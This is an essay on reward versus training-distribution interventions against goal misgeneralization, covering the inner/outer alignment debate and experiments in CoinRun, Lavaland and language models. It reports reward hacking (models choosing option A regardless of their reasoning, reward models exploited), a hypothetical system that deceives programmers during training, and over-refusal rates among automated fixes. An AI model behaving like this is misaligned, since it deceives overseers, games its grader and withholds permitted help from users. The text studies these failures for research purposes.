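In the game Cheese in the Corner, agents trained on randomly drawn levels stopped misgeneralizing only when about 10 percent of those levels were distinguishing levels. If only 1 percent were, an experimenter could produce the same training objective by multiplying the cheese reward in the distinguishing levels by 11.

If a policy can respond to each level separately, the best policy is optimal in every level that training might draw. Multiplying a level's rewards or changing how often training draws it doesn't change that policy, as long as the multipliers and probabilities stay above zero. These changes matter for imperfect policies, because they alter how much doing badly in a rare kind of level lowers a policy's expected return.

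The proxy-seeking policy in the earlier example failed in every distinguishing level, but those levels made up only 2 percent of the training levels, so its average was 0.02 below the best, within the tolerance of 0.05. Multiplying the rewards in the distinguishing levels by ten widens the gap to 0.2, or about 0.17 after dividing by Z to restore the original scale. The policy is now outside the tolerance, even though the training levels are the same.

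The original reward in this example was already the intended one. If an agent stopped misgeneralizing after the increase, it would be because the increase gave more weight to levels that were too rare, as a distribution intervention would. An experimenter might mistakenly conclude that the old reward had been wrong.

The equivalence has limits in both directions. If a kind of level has zero probability in training, multiplying that probability by any w still gives zero, so no multiplier could have helped the original CoinRun agents. Redrawing levels cannot change which of two policies earns more reward on a given level, so more varied courses would not have removed the boat's incentive to circle in CoastRunners. Removing that incentive requires changing the reward function.

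### When equal objectives train different agents

Two training runs with equivalent objectives can produce different agents. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) studies a similar choice in ordinary machine learning. If a data set contains two groups in the wrong proportions, a researcher can give the underrepresented group more weight or draw its examples more often. Both methods give the same average loss, the error that training tries to reduce, and the same average gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model.

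However, training usually estimates the gradient from a small random sample, and the two methods add different amounts of noise to that estimate. Weighting produces rare, large adjustments from the scarce group, whereas resampling produces more frequent, smaller ones.

In one example from An and colleagues, the two groups should have counted for 40 and 60 percent of the total but made up 90 and 10 percent of the data. The model had two stable solutions, one better than the other. Two runs started near the better solution with a learning rate (the step size) of 0.5. The run with weights moved to the worse solution within a few steps, while the run with resampling stayed near the better one. Their formulas imply that the better solution is stable at learning rates up to 2 with resampling, but only up to about 0.33 with weights.

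For the CoinRun example, the variance formula from An and colleagues suggests that using multipliers to raise the rare levels' effective share from 2 to 17 percent makes their term in the gradient variance about 8.5 times as large as actually drawing them 17 percent of the time would. Their toy examples are much simpler than a game-playing network, but they also found that resampling did better in experiments on regression, classification and a reinforcement-learning task.

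Reinforcement learning adds a further difference, because an agent has to find a reward before it can learn from it. An agent that never touches a misplaced coin earns nothing from it, however much the coin is worth. In the 2 percent CoinRun series, multiplying the coin's value by ten would leave the estimated number of random-coin episodes at 4,000, whereas redrawing the levels would raise it to about 34,000. If the training program keeps generating new levels, redrawing also gives the agent more distinct examples.

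The derivation shows that the two interventions give the same training objective, but they may not produce the same agent, because the result also depends on the learning algorithm. PPO, for example, limits each change to the policy, so a reward ten times as large need not produce ten times as much learning.

### Do the levels belong to the objective?

Alignment researchers often sort failures into outer and inner misalignment. Roughly, outer misalignment is a fault in the objective that a system trains on, and inner misalignment is a mismatch between that objective and the goal the trained system pursues. Researchers disagree about whether a gap in the training levels counts as outer or inner misalignment.

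Shah and colleagues explain the terms using three objectives adopted from Ortega and colleagues. The *ideal objective* is what the designers want, the *design objective* is what they actually train on, and the *revealed objective* is the one that best describes what the system does. Outer misalignment, or specification gaming, is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, while inner misalignment, or goal misgeneralization, is a gap between the design and revealed objectives.

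If the design objective is the reward function alone, the CoinRun failure is inner misalignment. But the designers also chose the training courses, where running to the end earned as much reward as seeking the coin.

Wentworth (2020), in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, treats the training environment as part of the objective. In his view, the objective is good performance in training, and it is aligned only if every system that performs well in training also performs well after deployment. He argues that if a policy that misbehaves after deployment was optimal in training, the objective is at fault because it gave a bad policy the highest score. If the policy was not optimal, the training algorithm failed to find a higher-scoring one. With perfect optimization, every failure to generalize would therefore be an outer alignment failure.

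His main example is human evolution, with reproductive fitness as the objective. Wanting birth control did not reduce fitness in the ancestral environment, because birth control pills did not exist, so he counts their modern use as an outer failure. Masturbation was possible in the ancestral environment and presumably reduced fitness slightly. He counts it as an inner failure, since evolution would have removed it if it had optimized fully. Birth control is like CoinRun training with no misplaced coins, while masturbation is like training with so few misplaced coins that running past them barely reduces the average reward.

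In the comments on Wentworth's post, Richard Ngo objected that training can never cover everything a system will meet, so in practice this definition would make every problem an outer one. He suspected that Wentworth was including the environment in the objective, while Ngo meant only the reward function. Ngo counts bad behaviour as an outer failure if the training reward function, or a natural extension of it, would reward that behaviour highly.

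Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment", replied that he also meant the objective function alone. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) calls an objective function outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, with perfect training and infinite data, has aims that are good for humans. "Infinite data" includes whatever the model encounters after training.

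The CoinRun reward passes this test, at least within the game, because a policy that is optimal wherever the coin is placed has to collect it. Maximizing paperclips fails, because more data would not make it a good objective. Hubinger would call the CoinRun failure a lack of *objective robustness*. He reserves "inner alignment" for *mesa-optimizers*, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective.

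Wentworth replied that infinite data does not remove the problem, because which policy does best on average depends on how often each situation occurs. His example is a system that predicts cancer from MRI scans. If some scans look the same but only some of the patients have cancer, the system has to go by the more common diagnosis, and the frequencies may change after training. This objection is strongest when a system cannot tell two situations apart. In the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the agent sees the whole grid, so the best policy is the same for any share of distinguishing levels above zero. The share still affects whether training gets close enough to that policy.

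After the discussion, Wentworth updated his post to accept that separating the objective from generalization was reasonable, although he found the names misleading. The dispute was mostly about what to call the failure, since both sides agreed that a system can perform well in training and still misbehave later.

It is reasonable to include the levels in the objective, because a training algorithm uses only the levels it draws, and values of R in other levels don't affect the result. The multiplier derivation also shows that two different pairs of R and Λ can rank every policy in the same way. If a designer chooses the right reward function but the wrong levels, the algorithm still optimizes the wrong average.

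Limiting "faulty objective" to faults in the reward function R, and treating the distribution of training levels Λ separately, is more useful for interpreting retraining experiments. An experimenter can change R while holding Λ fixed, and can work out how R would score a failed policy in a new level. If every gap in the levels also counted as a faulty objective, the boat that circles a lagoon and the agent that runs past a coin would get the same diagnosis, although correcting the reward could help only with the boat. Even under the narrower definition, a correct reward function does not guarantee adequate training.

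In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner (2022) rejects the approach of first writing an objective that captures what people want and then making a system care about it. He argues that a loss function does not have to express what people want, because its role is to shape what the network learns. On this view, giving ten times the intended reward for rare, misplaced coins would be fine if it produced an agent that sought coins.

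### The pull-request quiz

Rohin Shah tested how consistently researchers use these terms by giving a quiz to more than ten people who work full time on alignment. In the first scenario, an AI system writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Programmers merge each one they judge useful, and the system then receives a reward. The programmers always judge correctly during training. After deployment, the system builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging useless changes.

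The second scenario adds that the system knew it was in training. It wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers into thinking it was helpful, while already planning the farms.

Most of the researchers called the first scenario outer misalignment, and almost all called the second inner misalignment. These answers are inconsistent, because the second scenario only adds information to the first. If that information makes the failure clearly inner, the first scenario should have been at least ambiguous. Shah suggests that people may lean towards "outer" when a description focuses on the training process, and towards "inner" when it explains the trained system's reasoning.

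He considers three ways of classifying failures, one of which compares the ideal, design and revealed objectives. In the quiz, the failure is inner if the design objective is to write changes that programmers judge to be useful, and outer if it is to make programmers click "merge". Training gives the same rewards under either objective, so the classification depends on what reward people would have given for the behaviour on the farms.

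CoinRun largely avoids this problem because its reward function is a program, so anyone can check what reward it would give for a coin in a new place. *Outer vs inner misalignment* (Ngo, 2022) makes the related point that when the environment changes a lot, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the original reward function.

Another way to classify failures is to look only at the feedback the system received in training. A failure is outer if that feedback was incorrect, and inner if it was correct but the system generalized badly. Both quiz scenarios then count as inner, because the programmers judged every pull request correctly. But one could also hold that correct feedback rewards only useful work done for the right reasons. By that standard, the second scenario is outer, because the programmers rewarded an attempt to deceive them, and the first is ambiguous.

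Ngo also proposes asking whether incorrect rewards or inductive biases were the main cause of the misbehaviour. He suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent it. If a few easily corrected examples had a large effect, he calls the failure outer.

This measure can mislead when few levels distinguish the intended goal from the one the agent learned. Suppose a maze agent ignores misplaced cheese, and making that cheese worth 11 times as much in 1 percent of the levels solves the problem. Because the change affects so few levels, the failure might look like an outer alignment failure, even though the original rewards were correct. Shah objects more generally to looking for a main cause, because a failure often has no single root cause.

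Shah sees a practical advantage in judging only the feedback from training. If the feedback is wrong only for inputs that never occurred in training, correcting it does not change the resulting system. In the notation for a training run, if R and R′ give the same reward for every step an agent could take in the training levels, then

T(R, Λ, σ) = T(R′, Λ, σ)

Correcting a mistaken reward for stepping into lava, for instance, would not affect an agent whose training levels contained no lava. The experimenter would have changed the reward function, but the agent would receive the same rewards in training as before. If the agent still failed, that would not be evidence that the old reward was right.

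*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* gives another example, in which a system rewarded for correct answers kidnaps people and forces them to ask easy questions. Some people could blame the reward function for failing to penalize kidnapping, while others could say that the reward was right for a question-answering task and the system generalized badly. The post recommends stating what the reward function and the training process are each supposed to do. In a retraining experiment, this means saying what the reward function should cover before deciding whether it was wrong.

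### Specifying behaviour with levels

Researchers also use the word "specify" for both rewards and levels. In "specification gaming", the specification is the reward function or another source of feedback. But when Langosco and colleagues discuss the maze agent that chose a yellow gem over a red line, they write that more environment diversity or a different inductive bias may be necessary "to specify the intended OOD behavior". (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning outside the range of situations in training.)

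They had just explained that a correct reward function was not enough, so they were not confusing the two interventions. But a reader who associates specification with rewards could take this to mean that varied levels repair a faulty reward.

The word "underspecified" also causes confusion because it is used in two senses. Shah and colleagues use it for feedback that fits several goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use it for an environment that leaves some features open, such as the layout of a maze, until each level fills them in. They call this an "underspecified Markov decision process". An environment can be underspecified in this second sense even if its reward function is completely clear.

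It also makes sense to connect variety with specification, because designers need to know what to reward in any new level they add. In CoinRun, the reward function already covered coins in new places. In the maze with the yellow line, the designers would have to decide whether a red line or a yellow gem earns the reward before adding those objects to training. They might describe the result as more varied training, but they would also have extended the reward function. Developers face a similar choice when they add new prompts to a language model's training and people have to rate the answers.

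If the old reward function already determined the rewards in the new levels and the designers keep those rewards, they have changed only the training distribution, Λ. If they have to choose the rewards or replace the old ones, they have also changed the reward function, R.

Even when the levels stay the same, a new reward function changes what the agent does in training, and therefore which situations it learns from.

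## What can be learned from running both interventions together?

When a retraining experiment changes only the reward or only the levels, the result can depend on the one left unchanged. Placing CoinRun's coin at random greatly reduced the failure when agents earned reward for the coin. The same change would probably have done nothing for agents rewarded for reaching the end of the course. Finding out how the two interventions depend on each other requires training agents under all four combinations of reward and levels.

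### The four-way design

The four combinations, in the notation for a training run, are:

| | Narrow levels, Λ | Broad levels, Λ′ |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward, R | T(R, Λ, σ), where the failure appeared | T(R, Λ′, σ) |
| Corrected reward, R′ | T(R′, Λ, σ) | T(R′, Λ′, σ) |

The broad levels must be the same under both rewards. The original reward, R, must stay as designed, even if it turns out to be wrong in one of the new levels. R′ should change what earns reward but not how much, because larger rewards in rare levels have much the same effect as more of those levels. The experimenter then tests all four sets of agents on the same levels and counts failures from their behavior, since success may be defined differently under R and R′.

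The original combination fails by assumption. The other three results support different diagnoses:

| What cures the failure | R′ with Λ | R with Λ′ | R′ with Λ′ | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | Cured | Fails | Cured | The old reward was wrong, and the narrow levels were good enough once it was corrected |
| Distribution alone | Fails | Cured | Cured | The narrow levels left room for a proxy goal, and the old reward was good enough in the broad ones |
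| Either one | Cured | Cured | Cured | The failure needed both a wrong reward and narrow levels |
| Only both | Fails | Fails | Cured | A wrong reward and narrow levels were each enough to cause the failure |
| Neither | Fails | Fails | Fails | Something else is at work, such as a missing skill, the wrong kind of variety or a mistake in R′ |

If removing either fault stops a failure, the failure needed both. If the failure persists until both are removed, either fault alone was enough to sustain it. This is why the diagnoses for "either one" and "only both" may look reversed.

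The failure could also disappear with one change but return when both are made. That would suggest R′ is wrong somewhere in the broad levels, or that those levels take longer to learn than the training allowed. An experimenter who stopped after the first successful run would miss this.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how four of these patterns can arise in the same task. Suppose that training leads an agent to adopt either the intended goal or a proxy. The intended goal earns 1 more than the proxy in each distinguishing level, and such levels make up a share α of training. The original reward also wrongly pays the proxy a bonus of b in every level. The average advantage of the intended goal is then

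A = α − b

Correcting the reward sets b to 0, and broadening the levels raises α to 0.10. Suppose also that the agent learns the intended goal only if A is at least 0.05.

| Original α | Original b | A with no change | A with corrected reward | A with broad levels | A with both | Cured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 | Reward alone |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.10 | Distribution alone |
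| 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | Either one |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | Only both |

The pattern also depends on how strong each intervention is. If the broad levels had α = 0.20, broadening alone would give A = 0.12 in the bottom row, and one change would fix a failure that had required both. It therefore makes sense to try several degrees of variety before settling on a diagnosis.

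Real agents rarely fail every time or never, so the experimenter will usually have four failure rates. If f is the rate for each combination, the calculation

I = f(R′, Λ) + f(R, Λ′) − f(R, Λ) − f(R′, Λ′)

gives the improvement from making both changes minus the sum of the improvements from making each alone. Suppose the failure rate is 80 percent at first, 60 percent with the corrected reward, 50 percent with the broad levels and 10 percent with both. The separate improvements add up to 50 points, but the joint improvement is 70, so I is 20 points. A positive value means that the changes work better together, as in the "only both" pattern. A negative value means that they partly do the same job.

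### Lava that no training level contains

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a gridworld called Lavaland in which a robot has to reach a target. The designer wants it to get there quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava, but she expects only dirt, grass and the target, so she writes her reward for those. The training map is 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. In the test map, 5 percent of the squares are lava.

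The robots in these experiments computed their routes directly from a reward function. Nobody retrained a policy, so the four outcomes below are deductions about what training would do.

In the simplest version of Lavaland, the reward for a route is a weighted count of the squares it crosses:

r = w_target n_target + w_dirt n_dirt + w_grass n_grass + w_lava n_lava

Here n is the number of squares of each type and w is the reward per square of that type. Suppose the target is worth 20, dirt −1 and grass −3. The original reward gives 0 for lava, and the corrected one gives −100. In a test level, the straight route to the target crosses four squares of dirt and two of lava, and a detour crosses ten squares of dirt. The straight route scores 16 under the original reward and −184 under the corrected one, while the detour scores 10 under both.

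If training contains no lava, correcting the reward alone has no effect. n_lava is 0 on every route, so the original and corrected rewards are the same for everything the agent could do in training. If the agent walked into lava after training with the original reward, it will also do so after training with the corrected one.

An experimenter can sometimes show without retraining that replacing the reward R with R′ would have produced the same agent. To do this, they record every step of the failed run and calculate the reward R′ would have given for it. Suppose R′ matches R on every step the agent took, even if the two differ elsewhere. The first batch of play depends only on the seed and the levels, so a new run using R′ and the same seed would begin with the same batch, receive the same rewards and make the same first update to the network. The second batch would then be the same too,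 and so on to the end of training, as long as the software adds no randomness of its own.

Adding lava levels while keeping the original reward makes matters worse, because the agent earns 6 more for crossing lava than for taking the detour, so training teaches it to cross. An agent that had never seen lava might have crossed it or avoided it, depending on how the network treated an unfamiliar square. The agent has a reason to go round only if the experimenter makes both changes, because crossing lava then earns it 194 less than the detour.

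This is the "only both" pattern, and it means there is no answer to which single fault was responsible. An experimenter who corrects the reward first sees no improvement until the lava levels are added, and might conclude that the lack of those levels was the problem. One who adds the levels first would give all the credit to the reward correction. Splitting the credit equally would be a convention, since neither change helps without the other.

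The usual labels, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, don't help much here either. Training on the narrow levels gives the same policy under both rewards, so either reward can be used to score that policy's walk through the lava. The original reward favours the walk, which suggests specification gaming, while the corrected one penalizes it, which suggests goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues judge a failure only by the feedback given in training. By that standard, this one is goal misgeneralization under both rewards, because the feedback was right on every square the agent could reach.

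Correcting the reward is enough, however, for a robot that plans from the reward function, like those Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested. It calculates the value of each route when it encounters the lava, so it uses the new penalty immediately. A trained policy doesn't use the reward function after training, and the penalty can affect it only through training steps that incurred the penalty. The same correction would therefore leave a trained agent unchanged.

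A reward function can also give lava a value that the designer didn't choose. In a harder version of Lavaland, the designer trains a classifier to recognize dirt, grass and the target, and attaches rewards to its output. The classifier has to label lava as one of these three. There is a fair chance that it will label at least one lava square as the target, which would give the robot a reason to seek out that square. Adding lava levels to training without fixing this reward would teach an agent to seek out the mislabeled squares.

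Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to avoid the lava without either correction. Their robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that she was likely to write the weights w̃ if they produce good behaviour in the training environment M̃, judged by her true weights w\*:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w\*ᵀφ(ξ)])

Here ξ is a route the robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃, φ(ξ) describes the squares on that route, and β is how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing rewards. No training route crosses lava, so the designer's choice of weights gives no information about w\*_lava. The robot plans for the worst value it considers plausible, so it goes around the lava. This method changes how the robot uses R and Λ but not R and Λ themselves. Its drawback is excessive caution, since a robot that avoids anything unfamiliar would also avoid a giant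 pot of gold.

### The missing half of CoinRun

CoinRun would have the same structure if its designers had mistakenly rewarded the agent for reaching the right-hand end. Armstrong and colleagues treat this end reward and the real coin reward as equal on every standard course, so correcting the mistake on those courses should make little or no difference.

| | Coin always at the end | Coin at random in some levels |
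|---|---|---|
| Reward for reaching the end | Prediction: runs past misplaced coins | Prediction: still runs past misplaced coins |
| Reward for the coin | Published: generally runs past misplaced coins | Published: runs past them much less often |

Langosco and colleagues rewarded every agent in their series for getting the coin, so their results fill only the bottom row and show only the effect of moving the coin when the reward is already right. If the top row's predictions are correct, a designer who started with the end reward would have to change both the reward and the levels, as in Lavaland.

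The prediction in the top right depends on whether touching the coin ends the episode, as it does in the version that Langosco and colleagues used. If it does, then under the end reward, touching a coin halfway along the course would stop the agent from reaching its reward, and training would probably teach it to avoid coins. It should then collect fewer coins than an agent that ignores them and hits some by accident. If touching a coin had no effect, the agent would have no reason to avoid coins and should collect about as many as an agent that ignores them.

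One published result comes close to the top row. Armstrong and colleagues' "prudent" agent, which maximized the average of an end reward and a coin reward, got fewer misplaced coins than the agent that used only the coin reward. This fits the prediction that broader levels help less when the reward is partly wrong, but the paper does not report an agent trained on random-coin levels with only the end reward.

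Of these studies, Brown and Young's maze experiments come closest to a four-way design, because they varied both rewards and levels. They trained 298 agents to reach objects of different colours and shapes, and some of the agents trained in mazes that also held a distractor, a second object that earned no reward. Adding a distractor while keeping the goal is a distribution intervention. Changing the goal in a maze without a distractor changes the reward and the levels together, because the rewarded object is the only one there. An intervention on the reward alone would keep both objects in the mazes and swap which one earned the reward. Brown and Young also did not start with a failure and test which change fixed it.

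### Controls

Each combination of interventions needs several seeds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and found that changing only the seed could switch an agent's preference from colour to shape. Even a perfect record over a few seeds is weak evidence. If five agents all pursue the intended goal, the true failure rate across seeds could still be as high as about 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With ten agents, the limit falls to about 26 percent.

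The four combinations also need the same amount of training, since longer training can sometimes remove a proxy goal without any change to the reward or levels. All the agents should start from new networks, even though continuing to train the failed agent would take less compute. Brown and Young found that agents kept valuing features of their first goal after training on a second, even when the second goal lacked those features. The failed agent might therefore keep its old proxy under a combination that would never have produced that proxy in a new network.

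Another useful run adds variety that should make no difference, such as new terrain with the coin still at the end. If this run also fixes the failure, the extra coin positions were not what mattered. It is worth running even when the answer seems obvious, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that backgrounds unrelated to the reward affected which object agents chose. They gave agents trained to reach a yellow line a choice between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. With textured backgrounds, most agents preferred the gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. With plain black backgrounds in training and testing, the results for red and green lines looked much more alike.

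Experimenters need to measure capability and goals on the same test levels to tell a missing skill from a wrong goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured capability by average episode length. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach one of the objects, while a randomly moving agent took 96, so an agent that picked the wrong object in 4 steps had kept its skills. They note that the average can mislead, because an agent that solves most levels in 4 steps but gets stuck in the rest could average 200.

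An experiment that combines both interventions needs a baseline for how often agents succeed by accident. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made one object invisible, agents heading for the visible object still stepped on the invisible one about 20 percent of the time, so they counted choosing an object 80 percent of the time as a full preference. In a four-way CoinRun experiment, the accidental rate could differ between combinations, because an agent that survives longer passes more coins. Testing every agent with the coin visible and then invisible would show how much of its success depends on seeing the coin.

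Some test levels should put the coin or the lava where it never appeared in training. Otherwise, an agent that had only learned to handle a few particular positions would seem to no longer misgeneralize.

Running ten seeds for each of the four combinations and for the run with irrelevant variety would require 50 training runs. In CoinRun, these would take 1,500 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, at the 30 hours per run that Langosco and colleagues needed. The simplified maze of Ramanauskas and Şimşek suits the design well and takes about 40 minutes per run, or roughly 33 hours in total. The original reward could be given for touching anything yellow, and the corrected reward for touching any line. Narrow levels would contain only yellow lines, on which the two rewards agree, and broad levels would add red lines and yellow gems.

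## Do the two interventions come apart in language models?

Developers can change a language model's reward or its training distribution separately, but a single batch of new data often changes both. Most experiments that isolate one of the changes are from 2025 and 2026 and use fairly small models.

### Prompts and graders

In language-model training, a prompt or task takes the place of a level, and the training distribution Λ gives the probability of drawing each prompt. A grader assigns the reward. The grader can be a person, a program that checks answers, or a *reward model*, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

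Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the usual training objective as

U(π) = E[ r(x, y)/c − D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, r is the grader's score and c is a constant. The last term is a penalty that grows as the model's answers diverge from those of a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The CoinRun agents started as untrained networks, but a language model already has tendencies before reinforcement learning, and the penalty helps preserve them. An experimenter therefore has to hold the starting model fixed as well.

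The penalty also breaks an equivalence that holds in ordinary reinforcement learning, where multiplying the rewards in rare levels gives the same objective as drawing those levels more often. If the model can respond to each prompt separately, the best policy under this objective is

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/c)

This formula includes the size of the reward but not the frequency of the prompt. Suppose the starting model refuses a harmful request 10 percent of the time, and the grader scores a refusal higher than a harmful answer by c. The best policy then refuses 23 percent of the time. Tripling the difference in scores raises this to 69 percent, while tripling the number of such prompts leaves it at 23 percent. Real models fall short of the best policy, so extra prompts can still bring them closer to it, but they don't change what that policy is.

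As with CoinRun's levels, the reward distinguishes policies only by how well they score in training. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) treats a model as a weighted mixture of policies and predicts that reinforcement learning will shift weight towards the policy with the highest reward on the training prompts.

### One batch of labels, two changes

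Suppose developers add 1,000 harmful requests to the training prompts, ask people to compare answers to them, and refit the reward model on the comparisons. The language model trains on different prompts, so Λ has changed. The refitted reward model may also score answers to the old prompts differently, which would change R too. If the language model behaves better, either change could be responsible.

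Developers can separate the changes by controlling which data reach the grader and which reach the language model.

| Retraining run | Grader | Prompts for the language model | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel the old prompts and refit the grader | New | Old | Reward |
| Label new prompts, but use them only to refit the grader | New | Old | Reward |
| Add new prompts and score them with the old grader | Old | Old and new | Distribution |
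| Label new prompts and use them for both | New | Old and new | Both |

The second row changes only the language model's reward. It may look like a distribution intervention because it uses more varied data, but the language model never trains on the new prompts.

"The old grader" can mean two things. Developers could freeze the old reward model, or they could keep the old labelling instructions and collect fresh labels. These options differ when the reward model was not trained on anything like the new prompts, because its scores there are guesses that the developers did not choose. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* describes this problem in a setting where a perfect reward signal exists but costs too much to use directly. A reward model trained as a substitute is wrong in some unfamiliar cases, and the policy may exploit those errors. A program that checks answers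 to arithmetic problems largely avoids this problem, since the same check applies to any new question.

Supervised fine-tuning has no separate reward, because each training example pairs a prompt with a target answer. The closest equivalents to reward and distribution interventions are, respectively, replacing the answers to the same prompts and adding new prompts with answers written by the same rule.

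Sometimes there is no training reward to correct. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, with ten example dialogues in which the computer asked the user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. When there were none, it generated redundant questions, such as what the value of 6 was, although its prompt included an instruction to give the answer once every variable was known. None of the examples was wrong, so the natural remedy is to add one with no unknowns.

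### The shoplifting answer

An older case shows that the two explanations can be hard to tell apart afterwards. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, on human preferences to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. When someone asked it how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice, while the original GPT-3 had only continued the prompt with more questions.

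Shah and colleagues discussed this in 2022 as a possible example of goal misgeneralization and speculated that training had included few harmful requests. The goals "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would cause harm" lead to the same behaviour on innocuous questions, so the model could have learned the first when its designers wanted the second.

They also suggested that the labellers might have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal, because OpenAI had told labellers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness during training. In that case the feedback would have been wrong, and the failure would not be goal misgeneralization.

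The most informative retraining run would add many harmful requests while keeping the original labelling instructions. If the model failed only because such requests were rare, labellers would favour refusals and the model should improve. If it failed because labellers preferred the harmful advice, training on the extra prompts would reinforce that advice. Relabelling the old prompts with harmlessness first is less informative, because if the old set contained almost no harmful requests, there would be little to relabel and the failure could persist under either explanation.

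Asking labellers to compare the shoplifting advice with a refusal under the original instructions would take even less work. Shah and colleagues did not reach a conclusion about this case, but one of InstructGPT's developers told them that the rewards for such answers were probably noisy, with some labellers preferring the harmful answer and others not. If labellers were evenly split, adding prompts would favour neither behaviour, and developers would need to change both the instructions and the prompts.

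Adding harmful requests to the training data can also introduce a new proxy. If the only refusals in training are to questions about theft, the model might learn to refuse any question that mentions theft, including one from a shopkeeper who wants to prevent it.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner found a version of this problem in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), where AI agents proposed and tested ways of fixing failures in other models. When the agents optimized for a single benchmark of harmful requests, HarmBench, the methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1 percent of the gap to a perfect score. Methods that passed a check for excessive refusal closed 28.6 percent. Across the single-benchmark runs, trained models answered as few as 6 percent of harmless requests, against a required minimum of 58 percent.

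One remedy is to train on pairs of prompts that differ only in the feature that should matter. Chen and colleagues report that 55 percent of the agents' methods used matched examples like these. In one method for making a model more honest, prompts contained either a false statement or a true one worded the same way. The target answers corrected the false statement and continued from the true one, so a rule of contradicting every inserted statement would have failed on the true half of each pair. These prompts play the same role as distinguishing levels, but the target answers are also new labels, so a successful run would not show whether the prompts or the labels were responsible.

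### When the correct answer was always option A

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes a language-model counterpart of the CoinRun experiment. The researchers turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions and trained models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on 1,266 of them. The correct answer was always option A in one condition and was shuffled among the four positions in the other. The questions, options and reward were otherwise the same, so comparing the conditions isolates the effect of the training distribution.

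Models were rewarded for choosing the correct option and following the required format. The reward was correct on every question in both conditions. But when the correct answer was always A, a model could earn the full reward by choosing A without solving the questions, so the share of prompts that distinguished the two strategies was zero.

The researchers tested the models on 135 new problems with shuffled answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got about 67 percent right after training with shuffled answers. After training with the correct answer always at A, it chose A about 99 percent of the time and got about 26 percent right, close to chance. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters chose A 94 percent of the time after the same biased training, but the larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate, so the outcome also depended on the model.

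The affected models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option, and sometimes reached the right number but chose A anyway. A language model acting as judge found this kind of mismatch in 66 percent of test answers from the biased Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, compared with 6 percent after shuffled training. A stricter check on the last number in the reasoning found it in 19 percent of the biased model's answers and none of the other's. The true rate is uncertain, but both measures suggest that the biased model could still do the mathematics but had learned the wrong goal.

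A further test showed that the rule was about position. Mishra and colleagues gave the models a choice between a harmful option and honest work, and swapped their positions. The biased 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the harmful option in 84 percent of 50 samples when it was option A, and never when it was option B. A single prompt is weak evidence about the model's values, but a model that preferred harm would not have stopped choosing the harmful option when it became option B.

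The reward for choosing the correct option needed no correction, but a different reward might still have helped on the same questions, because a grader can examine a language model's reasoning as well as its answer. Suppose the grader gave extra reward whenever the chosen option matched the reasoning. A model that always chose A would lose the extra reward when its reasoning led to a wrong number. Some of the biased questions would then distinguish always choosing A from following the reasoning, without any change to where the correct answers appear. On those questions, however, the extra reward would compete with the reward for the correct option. Mishra and colleagues did not reward agreement between reasoning and answer.

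They tried to repair the biased models by training them for another 200 steps on shuffled answers with the same reward. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the mismatch between reasoning and answer fell below 1 percent. But two of the runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A on about 84 percent of 50 questions from MMLU, a test covering many school and university subjects. Models of that size trained on shuffled answers from the start chose A on 24 to 32 percent of these questions.

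Shuffling the answers may still have been the right remedy, because the repair started from models that had already learned the shortcut. Brown and Young's maze agents similarly kept assigning value to features of an earlier goal after training on a new one. Developers of large language models can rarely start again from an untrained network, so they are more likely to test interventions on a model that is already trained. If that model only partly recovers, they can miss that changing the training distribution from the start would have prevented the failure.

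### Correcting a learned grader

A reward intervention is harder to carry out when the reward is itself a trained network. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers identified behaviours that earned a language model undeserved reward. They retrained the reward model on new data targeting those behaviours, built from answers produced during the failed run. A language model trained with the new reward model improved on the MindEval benchmark at first and then got worse, while the reward model's scores kept rising. The same thing had happened with the old reward model.

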